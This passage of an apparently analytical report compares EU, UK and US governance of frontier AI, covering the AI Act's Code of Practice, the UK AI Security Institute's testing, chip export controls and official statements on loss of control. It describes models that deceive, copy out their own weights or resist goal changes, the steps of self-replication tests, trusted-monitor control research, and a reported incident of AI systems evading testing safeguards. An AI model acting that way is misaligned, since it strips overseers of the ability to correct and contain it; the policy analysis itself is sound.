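- **Loss of control:** people lose control of the model, for instance because it deceives them, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.
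- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model strategically distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

For each of these, the signatory works out scenarios in which the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the result with "risk tiers" defined in a document called a framework. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and there must be at least one that the model has not yet reached. For biological weapons, a company might set one tier for models that help a novice follow a published protocol and a higher one for models that help an expert invent something new. The signatory must also say what safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when it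 will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier its models have reached so far.

A signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for what its tests might have missed. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. This goes further than Article 55, because a company that took the commitment literally might have to stop a training run.

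Each company decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees a safeguard in making providers set their criteria beforehand, so that they can't relax them when a release is due. This does constrain providers, but a signatory may still revise its framework as long as it keeps the framework state-of-the-art, records how and why it changed it, and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days. A company under pressure from a competitor could therefore move a risk tier, and the AI Office would have to decide whether the stated reason was good enough.

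The Code also encourages independent evaluation. Before release, a signatory that uses no independent evaluator must justify the omission in its report to the AI Office. After release, every signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, to that version's written reasoning steps where these exist, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Access to the least safeguarded version is valuable because a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still contain a lot of information about them, which someone could obtain by removing the refusals. A signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and it normally may not delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

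These requirements are looser for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The comparison model can be one that the company released before the Code existed, if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The exception spares companies from repeating tests on minor variants. It depends heavily on benchmarks, since the new model can score at most negligibly higher than the old one.

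A company must say which attackers its security is meant to stop. The list must include hostile outsiders comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend, as well as insiders. Samwald and colleagues count AI models among the possible insiders, because a model might copy its own weights out of the company's systems. They don't require the list to include foreign intelligence services, though these could count as "other expected threat actors". A drafter concerned mainly with keeping China from getting European or American models would probably have put them near the top. The security duties end once the company publishes the weights, and they don't apply to a model less capable than one that anybody can already download.

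The deadline for first reporting an incident depends on the harm and runs from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
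| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period begins once the company reasonably suspects a causal link, even if it hasn't confirmed one. The company then provides updates at least every four weeks while the case is unresolved and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The main document a company gives the AI Office is the Model Report, in which it explains why it considers the risks acceptable, what foreseeable conditions would change that judgement, and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. The company also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can see what a score means. The report is due by the day of release. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may submit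 the full version up to 15 business days later, with a shorter interim report in the meantime. The public could then be using a model for three weeks before officials see the full test results.

### Who signed

By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

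The number of signatures overstates how many companies have taken on the safety commitments, because the Commission describes the Safety and Security chapter as relevant to only a small number of providers. A company that trains modest models can sign without having to set a risk tier. Signing has practical consequences for the largest American developers. Declining to sign doesn't exempt a company from Article 55, but the company loses a ready-made way to comply with it.

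### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Companies had to comply from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

The AI Office can now demand the documents that a provider has to keep and any further information it needs to judge compliance, under the provision reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. If that information is insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission may appoint outside experts for this and may request access to the model through a software interface or other technical means, including its source code. A company that refuses access risks a fine, which is the main legal difference from a purely voluntary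 testing scheme.

The Commission can also request changes, but these powers are unevenly drafted. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, it can ask a provider to take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover general-purpose models generally, but this power doesn't mention Article 55. Before asking a company to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, it can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model without meeting that condition, as long as it considers the step necessary and appropriate. During talks with the AI Office, a company may offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

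Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The ceiling is therefore €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists the grounds for a fine: breaking the relevant rules, withholding or falsifying information, ignoring a requested measure, and refusing access to a model. The first ground covers Article 55, so a company can be fined for neglecting its safety duties despite the gap in the power to request measures. The company must have acted intentionally or negligently. It has a right to be heard, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

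The Commission still prefers "technical compliance dialogue", in which officials discuss a company's practices with it, according to its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It expected to continue and perhaps intensify these discussions after August 2026, and to use its formal powers where dialogue proved insufficient.

### Research and testing before release

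Two exemptions limit how early these rules apply. Article 2(6) exempts models built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) is much wider. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, it exempts "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before they are "placed on the market or put into service", but does not exempt testing in real-world conditions.

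The explanatory text on artificialintelligenceact.eu extends the second exemption to "product-oriented" research, which is most of what a commercial AI laboratory does. The definition of a general-purpose model similarly excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market.

These words fit poorly with the rest of the rules. Article 52 can require a company to notify the Commission before training has finished. Article 55 requires it to address risks that stem from development. Samwald and colleagues call for lighter tests throughout a model's life, including before release. One possible reading is that a company planning to release a model on the European market must prepare early, and that the Commission can hold it to account for that preparation once the model is on the market. On that reading, the rules would not cover a model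 that never reaches the market, at least while the company only develops and tests it.

The law is harder to apply when a company keeps a model to itself and uses it, for example to write the company's software or help build the next model. It remains an open question whether this counts as development or as putting the model into service. The European Commission's *General FAQ* takes the view that duties can apply to a model used for internal processes if those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights in the EU. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) goes further, interpreting the Act's exception for purely internal use as not covering models with systemic risk. A company could still argue that the plain words of Article 2(8) exempt work to improve its own models.

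The exemption matters little for weapons and cyberattacks by outsiders, who can't misuse an unreleased model unless someone steals it. It matters more for loss of control, because a model capable of deceiving its makers or copying itself could do so during training or an internal test, weeks before any release. The exception for real-world testing may not help, since the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory or a simulation. A laboratory test that unexpectedly reaches the open internet doesn't fit that definition well. The Code's reporting deadlines do cover a model that copies out its own weights, and its drafters wanted companies to track incidents throughout a model's life. But that is a commitment by signatories, and how far the Act obliges anyone to honour it before release depends on the same disputed wording.

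### How much of the text is about catastrophe

Little of the EU AI Act deals with the most capable models, and nearly all of its bans and high-risk rules could have been written without any concern about runaway AI. The European Commission lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and apps that undress people in photographs. Its list of high-risk uses includes software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who gets a loan. Safety components in transport and other critical infrastructure come closest to mass harm, but the concern there is mostly that a particular product will fail.

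The articles on systemic risk also cover more than catastrophe. Their references to public health, safety and public security can all cover mass death, and those to fundamental rights and "society as a whole" take in discrimination, surveillance and damage to elections. A model can therefore count as a systemic risk even if it is unlikely to kill anyone. The binding articles don't single out catastrophe, but the Commission's 2024 explanation gives chemical and biological weapons and problems of control as examples, so officials read the definition as including it.

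The Code puts much more emphasis on catastrophe. Three of its four compulsory risks are the routes to catastrophe already described: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The fourth, manipulation, mainly concerns democracy and rights. A company must always set measurable tiers for these four risks. For other risks, such as discrimination or threats to privacy, it can use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. Samwald and colleagues list fourteen capabilities as possible sources of risk. More than half involve weapons, hacking or models acting on their own (including evading oversight, replicating and automating AI research), and only one refers to fundamental rights.

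The Code still covers wider concerns. A company must also consider risks to mental health, free expression, the environment, animal welfare and much else, and the reporting rules apply after a single death or a breach of fundamental rights. The Code lists improving the EU's internal market and promoting the uptake of AI first among its objectives. That order comes from the Act's first article, so it is weak evidence of what the Code's drafters cared about most.

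Rivalry between states does not explain these texts well, because under the Code both American and European companies must assess whether they could lose control of their own models. Economic advantage is harder to rule out as a motive, since rules that apply to everyone can still fall mainly on American companies when those companies train most of the largest models. But a protectionist could have burdened them with almost any paperwork, so it would be strange to choose an assessment of whether people can still shut a model down, and to require it of Mistral, a French company, as well.

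The text is therefore good evidence that fear of catastrophe shaped the Code, but weaker evidence that the Act's special duties would not exist without that fear. A legislature worried about biased or manipulative models with hundreds of millions of users might also have required their makers to test them, report incidents and keep them secure. But it would have had no obvious reason to write the Code's section on loss of control. No company has to sign the Code, but one that declines must still convince the Commission that it has dealt with systemic risk. Whether that includes loss of control depends on how the Commission, and eventually a court, interprets a definition of systemic risk that does not mention it.

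## What the UK institute can and cannot do

AISI can't make a developer hand over a model, hold up a release while it finishes its tests, or order anyone to fix what the tests find. A company that refuses it access risks little more than embarrassment, whereas the European Commission can fine a company that refuses to let it evaluate a model.

### A research body inside a ministry

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, and describes itself as a research organisation that informs governments "so they can keep the public safe". It grew out of a taskforce the government set up in 2023. No Act of Parliament defines its job or protects it from ministers, who can change its priorities by announcement. In February 2025 they gave it a new team on criminal misuse and said it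 would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

When the government founded AISI, it said the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would take no responsibility for a developer's decision to release one. A company can therefore release a model even if the model does badly in the institute's tests.

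Britain has laws that cover some AI products. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) describes legislative action to make chatbots comply with the Online Safety Act. But that act deals with illegal and harmful content, and is of little use against a model that could help design a pathogen or escape its developer's control.

### How AISI gets hold of a model

DSIT reports that AISI has access agreements with the major frontier developers and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. These agreements don't guarantee that AISI will see any particular model. Anthropic let AISI test its earlier models before release but withheld Claude Mythos 5.1, which it launched to approved partners on 1 September 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee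 that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, and pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Later that month, the White House made the request that cut off AISI's access for 17 days. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior official said the same policy had applied to every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. That policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's early test of Astra, unless American agencies had already finished reviewing it.

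On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the government had spent weeks working with Washington and the developers to keep the institute's access. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as saying that AISI was now evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*, Google had said it would restrict the model to vetted cyber security experts. When companies release models in stages like this, a "pre-release" test may happen after some outsiders already have the model.

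AISI needs nobody's permission to test an open-weight model after its developer has published it, but by then a warning comes too late.

### From access to findings

A pre-deployment test requires access to an unreleased model. The developer normally keeps the weights on its own servers and lets testers query the model remotely. The testers also need a version with the refusals and filters weakened or removed, which only the developer can supply before release.

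The testers then choose their tasks. AISI builds many of its tests with Inspect, free software that it wrote. A test in Inspect has a set of tasks, a procedure for giving them to the model, and a method of scoring the answers. The procedure includes any tools the model may use, such as a web browser. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, also use Inspect, which makes it easier for them to repeat one another's tests.

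The quickest tests are sets of questions that a computer can mark, but a model's high score doesn't show that a person could act on its answers. To investigate this, testers can have specialists spend hours trying to get dangerous help from the model, or run a trial that compares people who have the model with people who have only the internet. To test what a model might do without a person's help, they have it work through a long task, such as breaking into a simulated company network.

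Testers also need to repeat the tasks. Suppose an AI agent completes a simulated attack in 10% of attempts. A tester who ran it once would probably see it fail, but an attacker who ran it 20 times would have an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^20), if the attempts were independent. Similarly, testing cannot prove that a safeguard such as a filter never fails. If 300 independent attempts to get past it all fail, testers can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of such attempts would succeed, and an attacker could automate thousands of attempts.

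AISI reports its findings to the developer, ideally while there is still time to use them. The developer may add a filter, retrain the model or limit who can use it, and AISI may then test it again. The institute can also brief ministers and allied governments, and it publishes some of its results. But it does not control the schedule. A company hurrying to respond to a rival's launch might allow only a few days for testing, and finding nothing dangerous in that time is weak evidence that the model is safe.

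### What the institute studies

AISI's staff study chemical and biological misuse by testing whether a model gives an attacker help that he couldn't get elsewhere. They can't let volunteers make a pathogen, so they rely on written questions and harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. This work directly addresses the CBRN route to catastrophe, and DSIT named chemical and biological weapons first when it described the institute's focus in 2025.

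The main question in cyber security is whether a model can find software flaws and combine them into an attack. AISI works on this with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on the subject. The results are relevant to two routes to catastrophe. A criminal could use such a model to attack a power grid, and a model that had escaped human control would need many of the same skills to break out of its developer's computers and into other systems.

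Research on autonomy deals most directly with loss of control. Waiting to see whether a model escapes would be unsafe, so researchers test the smaller tasks an escape would require. The self-replication tests AISI published in 2025 cover obtaining computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up a copy on a new machine and keeping it running. A model that can't do one of these things is unlikely to manage the whole sequence. The tests measure ability but not harmful tendencies, which are harder to test for in models that can recognise a test.

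Work on safeguards covers the refusals, filters and monitoring that stop users from using a model's dangerous abilities. It mainly helps against weapons and cyberattacks, where the threat comes from a user. It helps much less with open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their makers intend. Control research assumes this might fail and looks for ways to limit the damage, for instance by having a weaker but more trusted model check a stronger one's actions before they take effect. Both address loss of control. AISI runs the Alignment Project, a fund that offers researchers grants of up to £1 million. According to the UK government, its advisers include Yoshua Bengio, who also led the international review, and the computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser. The government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition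 to safeguard AI development* reports that the fund has since grown to more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Much of this research doesn't require an unreleased model, so another loss of access would disrupt it less than the testing.

Some of AISI's work has little to do with catastrophe. Its criminal misuse team works with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes grants of up to £200,000 each for 20 projects aimed at protecting infrastructure and other systems that society depends on. These projects could help limit a disaster, but they could also help with an ordinary failure in a bank or a hospital.

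### Money and staff

The 2023 taskforce started with £100 million. In the June 2025 spending review, the government promised AISI £240 million. DSIT counts this as part of its research budget for the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, so it averages £60 million a year. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million and that of its American counterpart at $10 million. If the two British figures cover the same costs, the 2025 settlement would have left AISI with slightly less each year than it already had, even before inflation.

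In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million for AISI to test new systems, do research and develop technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). HM Treasury gives no period for this money, though the same announcement spreads £23 million for an institute on the economics of AI over three years. If AISI spent the £120 million evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it would have an extra £40 million a year, bringing its annual average to £100 million. Over a longer period, the annual increase would be smaller.

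AISI's technical staff grew from just over 30 in spring 2024 to more than 100 by the time of DSIT's 2026 report. That is large for a government testing body but small compared with the companies whose models it tests, and AISI has to split those staff between testing and all its research areas.

Under the October budget, a National Agentic Security Unit, rather than AISI, will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists a separate £40 million for the unit.

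### The case for asking nicely

The best argument for voluntary access is that companies may show more to a body that can't punish them. A developer that gives a regulator an unreleased model with its safeguards off may also give it evidence for a fine, so the developer's lawyers would have good reason to limit what the regulator sees. De Zoete credits AISI's "trusted relationships" with letting it test models that are a jump in capability for the whole industry.

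Voluntary testing was also quicker to start. The EU's AI Office could not demand a model for evaluation until August 2026, nearly three years after AISI was founded, and by then AISI had tested more than 30 models. AISI can also replace a test as soon as it becomes too easy for models. A regulator has to be more careful about changing its demands because a company may challenge them in court.

The argument about talent is weaker. Skilled researchers may prefer research to checking paperwork, but a body with legal powers could still employ them to do research. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has hired such people for less than private companies pay. This suggests that AISI's mission attracts them, and the mission could stay the same if the law changed.

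### The case for legal powers

The House of Commons committee that covers business and science accepts that AISI is good at testing but still wants compulsory rules. Its report, *Guardrails for Growth*, lists ten weaknesses in British safeguards, according to a summary by SCL, a British technology law association. These include the lack of any legal power to obtain models, verify developers' safety claims, or stop an unsafe release. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence also showed that they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

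The committee proposes a regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks, pause high-risk training, and delay or ban a release. Ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, and AISI would supply the technical evidence.

This division is meant to give Britain enforceable rules without losing AISI's expertise, but it might still damage the trust that AISI relies on. If the institute's findings could lead a regulator to block a launch, a developer would have almost as much reason to be guarded with AISI as with the regulator. But the law could require the developer to provide the version of a model that it would rather withhold. Whether Britain would gain overall depends largely on how much companies now help in ways that no law could compel, such as having an engineer explain why a test gave a misleading result. Britain hasn't tried compulsory access,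 so there is no direct evidence of what it would lose.

In September 2026, the companies' goodwill wasn't enough to keep AISI's access, but a British law might not have been enough either. Earlier in the year, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American company with conflicting orders from the British and US governments would probably obey the US government and, if it had to, keep the model off the British market. Even then, the law would have been useful because nobody in Britain could lawfully buy a model that AISI hadn't seen, but it wouldn't have protected Britain from people using the model elsewhere.

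A government can also obtain good findings and have no way to act on them. In his October speech, Narayan told developers not to release a system if they couldn't adequately control its risks. For the moment this was only a request, though he promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, complained that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports her criticism that even incident reporting was only under consideration, and might apply to hospitals and other essential services instead of AI companies.

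The government's growing ties to the companies are another reason to want firmer rules. OpenAI helps pay for the Alignment Project, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offered a new government biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Nothing in these arrangements suggests that AISI has softened a finding. Still, its independence would be easier to rely on if the companies had a legal duty to cooperate, because the government would then have less to lose by displeasing them.

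### A direct subject and little authority

Catastrophic risk is more central to AISI's work than to the US chip rules or the EU's systemic-risk rules. AISI's remit includes some ordinary crime, but its main research areas closely match the three routes to catastrophe.

Fear of catastrophe is the simplest explanation for that choice of subjects. Rivalry with China gives Britain some reason to study cyberattacks, but very little reason to look for ways to control an American company's model that doesn't follow instructions and then share the research. Economic advantage explains more than rivalry does. DSIT expects the institute's work to raise public confidence in AI and speed its adoption. The industry body techUK says in *Budget Bytes* (2026) that it asked for more money for AISI and values the credibility the institute brings Britain abroad. But if public confidence had been the only aim,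 a certificate that companies could put on their products would have served it better, and the government ruled that out at the start.

AISI's lack of authority is harder to explain by fear alone. If its staff learned that an unreleased model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, they could warn the developer and ministers, but the developer would still decide whether to release it. A frightened government might have accepted that in 2023, when hardly anyone knew how to test for such abilities and a law could easily have required the wrong tests. That reason has become less persuasive as AISI has gained experience. The government may also have had other reasons for leaving the institute without powers, such as worry about driving companies away, and the institute's design alone isn't enough to tell which reason mattered most.

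AISI's lack of powers leaves the largest gap before a model is ready for release. The institute has no right to see a model during training or while the developer's own staff are using it, and the Commons committee wants safeguards to apply at those stages too. Like the EU's exemption for research and testing, this gap matters most for loss of control, which could begin inside the company before AISI has anything to test.

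## What governments said the policies were for

American officials have defended the chip controls mainly by citing what China might do with the chips. European and British leaders have also warned that people could lose control of AI, and in November 2026 the British prime minister made that warning his main argument.

| Date | Who was speaking | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept–Oct 2022 | US officials, on the first chip rule | Chinese weapons and surveillance | No |
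| Sept 2023 | Ursula von der Leyen, European Commission | Not specified | Not specified, but she quoted a warning of extinction |
| Oct 2023 | Rishi Sunak, UK prime minister | Terrorists and criminals | Yes, as an unlikely case |
| Nov 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, at Bletchley | Yes | Yes |
| 2024 | EU legislators, in the AI Act's Recital 110 | CBRN weapons and cyberattacks | Yes |
| Jan 2025 | The White House, on the AI Diffusion Rule | Weapons, cyberattacks and surveillance | No |
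| Feb 2025 | Peter Kyle, UK technology secretary | Malicious actors | Yes |
| Sept 2026 | Leaders from 20 countries and the Commission's president | Only in general terms | Yes |
| Nov 2026 | US Commerce Department, on remote access to chips | Threats to US national security | No |
| Nov 2026 | Andy Burnham, UK prime minister | "Bad actors" | Yes, as his main point |

Governments tailor their official reasons to an audience and sometimes have to give reasons that satisfy a law, so none of these statements can prove a motive. A statement is better evidence when making it put the speaker at a disadvantage, or when the same government gave a different reason for another policy at the same time.

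### A lead over China

Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, gave the plainest account of the chip policy on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first rule. He told a conference on technological competition that the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. For advanced chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He was openly describing the policy as rivalry, to an audience unlikely to object.

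BIS gave narrower reasons in the preamble to the rule of 7 October. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to modernise its armed forces, to design and test weapons of mass destruction, and to monitor its citizens without regard for human rights. On weapons of mass destruction, officials had in mind a nuclear-armed state using supercomputers to simulate explosions and missile flight. That worry is much older than the concern about catastrophic AI, such as a chatbot that helps a terrorist. The complaint about surveillance doesn't fit neatly under prevention, rivalry or economic advantage. It may have been sincere, or it may have helped to win over allies who cared more about human rights than about American power.

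BIS also had a legal reason to write the preamble this way. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lists the purposes of export controls, including stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, restricting military programmes that threaten the United States or its allies, and protecting human rights. The preamble follows that list closely, and probably would have done so whatever the White House's motives were. The list has no obvious place for a fear that an American laboratory will lose control of its own model, so the absence of that fear from the chip rules is weaker evidence about the White House's motives than it seems.

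### Extinction enters official speech

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence warning signed by hundreds of researchers and executives. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted it to the European Parliament, saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She evidently didn't take the warning as a reason to build less AI in Europe, because in the same speech she offered European start-ups time on the EU's supercomputers to train their models. The speech shows that she was willing to talk about extinction while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act, but it can't explain why the Commission proposed the Act, which it had done in April 2021.

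Sunak quoted the same warning on 26 October, when he announced the AI Safety Institute. He said that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and that terrorists and criminals could exploit it. He added that humanity could lose control of AI completely in "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He told people not to lose sleep over this and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. He also argued against rushing to regulate, but said the country should not rely on AI companies to check their own work.

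Sunak's reasons matter more than most ministers' because the policy was largely his own. In the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the committee that vets former ministers' jobs called him the "driving force" behind the Bletchley summit. No law required him to justify the institute in any particular way. He had a political interest in hosting a summit and presenting Britain as a leader in AI, but he could have served it by warning only about weapons and cyberattacks. Talking about losing control of AI risked making him sound foolish. His officials seem to have noticed that risk. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, on why it is sometimes worth taking science fiction seriously.

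In the same document the government gave the institute a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". That is a modest aim for a body founded amid talk of extinction, since a government can be fully informed about a disaster and still fail to prevent it. The aim fits the institute's design, because preventing surprise requires access and good tests but no power to stop a release. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* also describes "huge opportunities" for productivity before it turns to risks that "could threaten global stability and undermine our values".

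The Bletchley Declaration followed on 1 November 2023. Its signatories, including the United States and China, wrote that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or not, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. They traced the danger to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that people could misuse a model or that a model might not do what people want. Since the two main rivals both signed, the fear was not only something that one of them used against the other. But the declaration was not binding and had to be acceptable to every signatory, so it is better evidence that no government objected to the wording than that every government was worried.

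American officials gave different reasons for different policies. On 17 October BIS tightened the chip rules, again citing China's military modernisation and its use of AI for surveillance. Officials added that the changes would slow China's work on frontier models, which could have military uses. Thirteen days later, Biden's order on reporting by AI developers listed evading human control among the dangers. The administration therefore recognised loss of control as a risk but did not give it as a reason for the chip controls. This was partly because of export law and partly because the officials working on chips were trying to hold China back.

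### What European legislators wrote into Recital 110

In Recital 110 of the AI Act, legislators described the systemic risks that general-purpose models could pose. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, which aren't binding but which courts use to interpret the articles. The legislators' examples included models that lower the barriers to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, interfere with critical infrastructure, copy themselves or train other models. They also listed bias, disinformation, threats to privacy, and a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city".

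Recital 110 also includes loss of control, using the Bletchley Declaration's words, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Legislators attributed the concern to "international approaches", so the recital is good evidence that they accepted an existing fear but weaker evidence that they would have arrived at it themselves. The binding definition of systemic risk doesn't mention loss of control, so the Commission could cite the recital if a company argued that the definition excludes it.

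The treaties shape the EU's stated reasons much as export law shapes the American ones. They require every EU law to state its reasons, and they let the EU pass common rules to keep its internal market working. The AI Act rests mainly on that power, so its drafters had to talk about the market even if some of them were thinking about pandemics. Nothing in the treaties obliged them to write about models that copy themselves, so the words about such models are the more revealing part of the recital.

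### American reasons after 2023

The White House's January 2025 summary of the AI Diffusion Rule came closest to a catastrophic-risk argument for chip controls. In it, the White House warned that powerful systems "in the wrong hands" could help develop weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and aid mass surveillance. The concern was now what an attacker could do with an AI model, whereas in 2022 BIS had worried mostly about supercomputers in Chinese weapons laboratories. But someone would have to choose to cause each of these harms. In the same summary, the White House also said it wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails", an economic aim unrelated to preventing a catastrophe.

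The Trump administration soon dropped most of the language about dangerous models. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In May BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation and offended dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier partners. In December 2025, a month before the Commerce Department changed the licensing policy, President Trump announced the decision to let H200 chips into China. He said it would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, under conditions that protected national security. He was defending a relaxation of the controls, so he had reason to stress its benefits.

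In November 2026, the department tightened the rules again, saying the new rule was meant to stop buyers from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in other countries. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* adds that the department wanted to treat remote access the same way as physical chips. The purpose of the restrictions themselves still has to be taken from the earlier rules, which BIS had justified mainly by reference to China's military. On the day of the announcement, Trump said that selling less advanced chips was "a good thing, not a bad thing".

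After 2023, the stated purpose of the chip policy changed more with the administration than with the technology. AI agents were far more capable in November 2026 than in January 2025, yet the Commerce Department cited national security in general, while Biden's White House had named particular weapons. If the government had been basing its explanation on the danger of the models, that explanation would more likely have become more specific than less as the models improved.

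### "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models"

By September 2026 other governments were talking about loss of control more directly than at any time since Bletchley. On 21 September Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a joint statement on the subject. According to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), they wanted to keep the most advanced models under humanity's control.

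The text appears in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission:

- **Nordic and Baltic countries:** Norway, Finland (both president and prime minister), Denmark, Iceland, Estonia and Latvia.
- **Rest of Europe:** Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain, Moldova and the European Commission, for which von der Leyen signed.
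- **Elsewhere:** Australia, Canada, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

Not every signatory led a government, as foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one more country had joined by the next day.

The signatories wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Unlike most earlier statements, theirs started from past incidents, citing AI systems that had got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) gives the July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as an example. The signatories didn't mention pathogens, chemical weapons or any hostile state.

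They asked companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, but their statement doesn't specify who would compel companies to run the tests. They asked governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider an institution that could set standards, check compliance and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out that the statement is not binding and doesn't define the thresholds.

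The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the statement at its launch. Their absence matters a great deal because the leading frontier developers are mostly American or Chinese. A government gives up very little by calling for tests of other countries' companies, so the statement is weak evidence of what its signatories would give up for safety. Von der Leyen's signature didn't commit the EU's 27 member states, and the leaders of only eight had signed at the launch.

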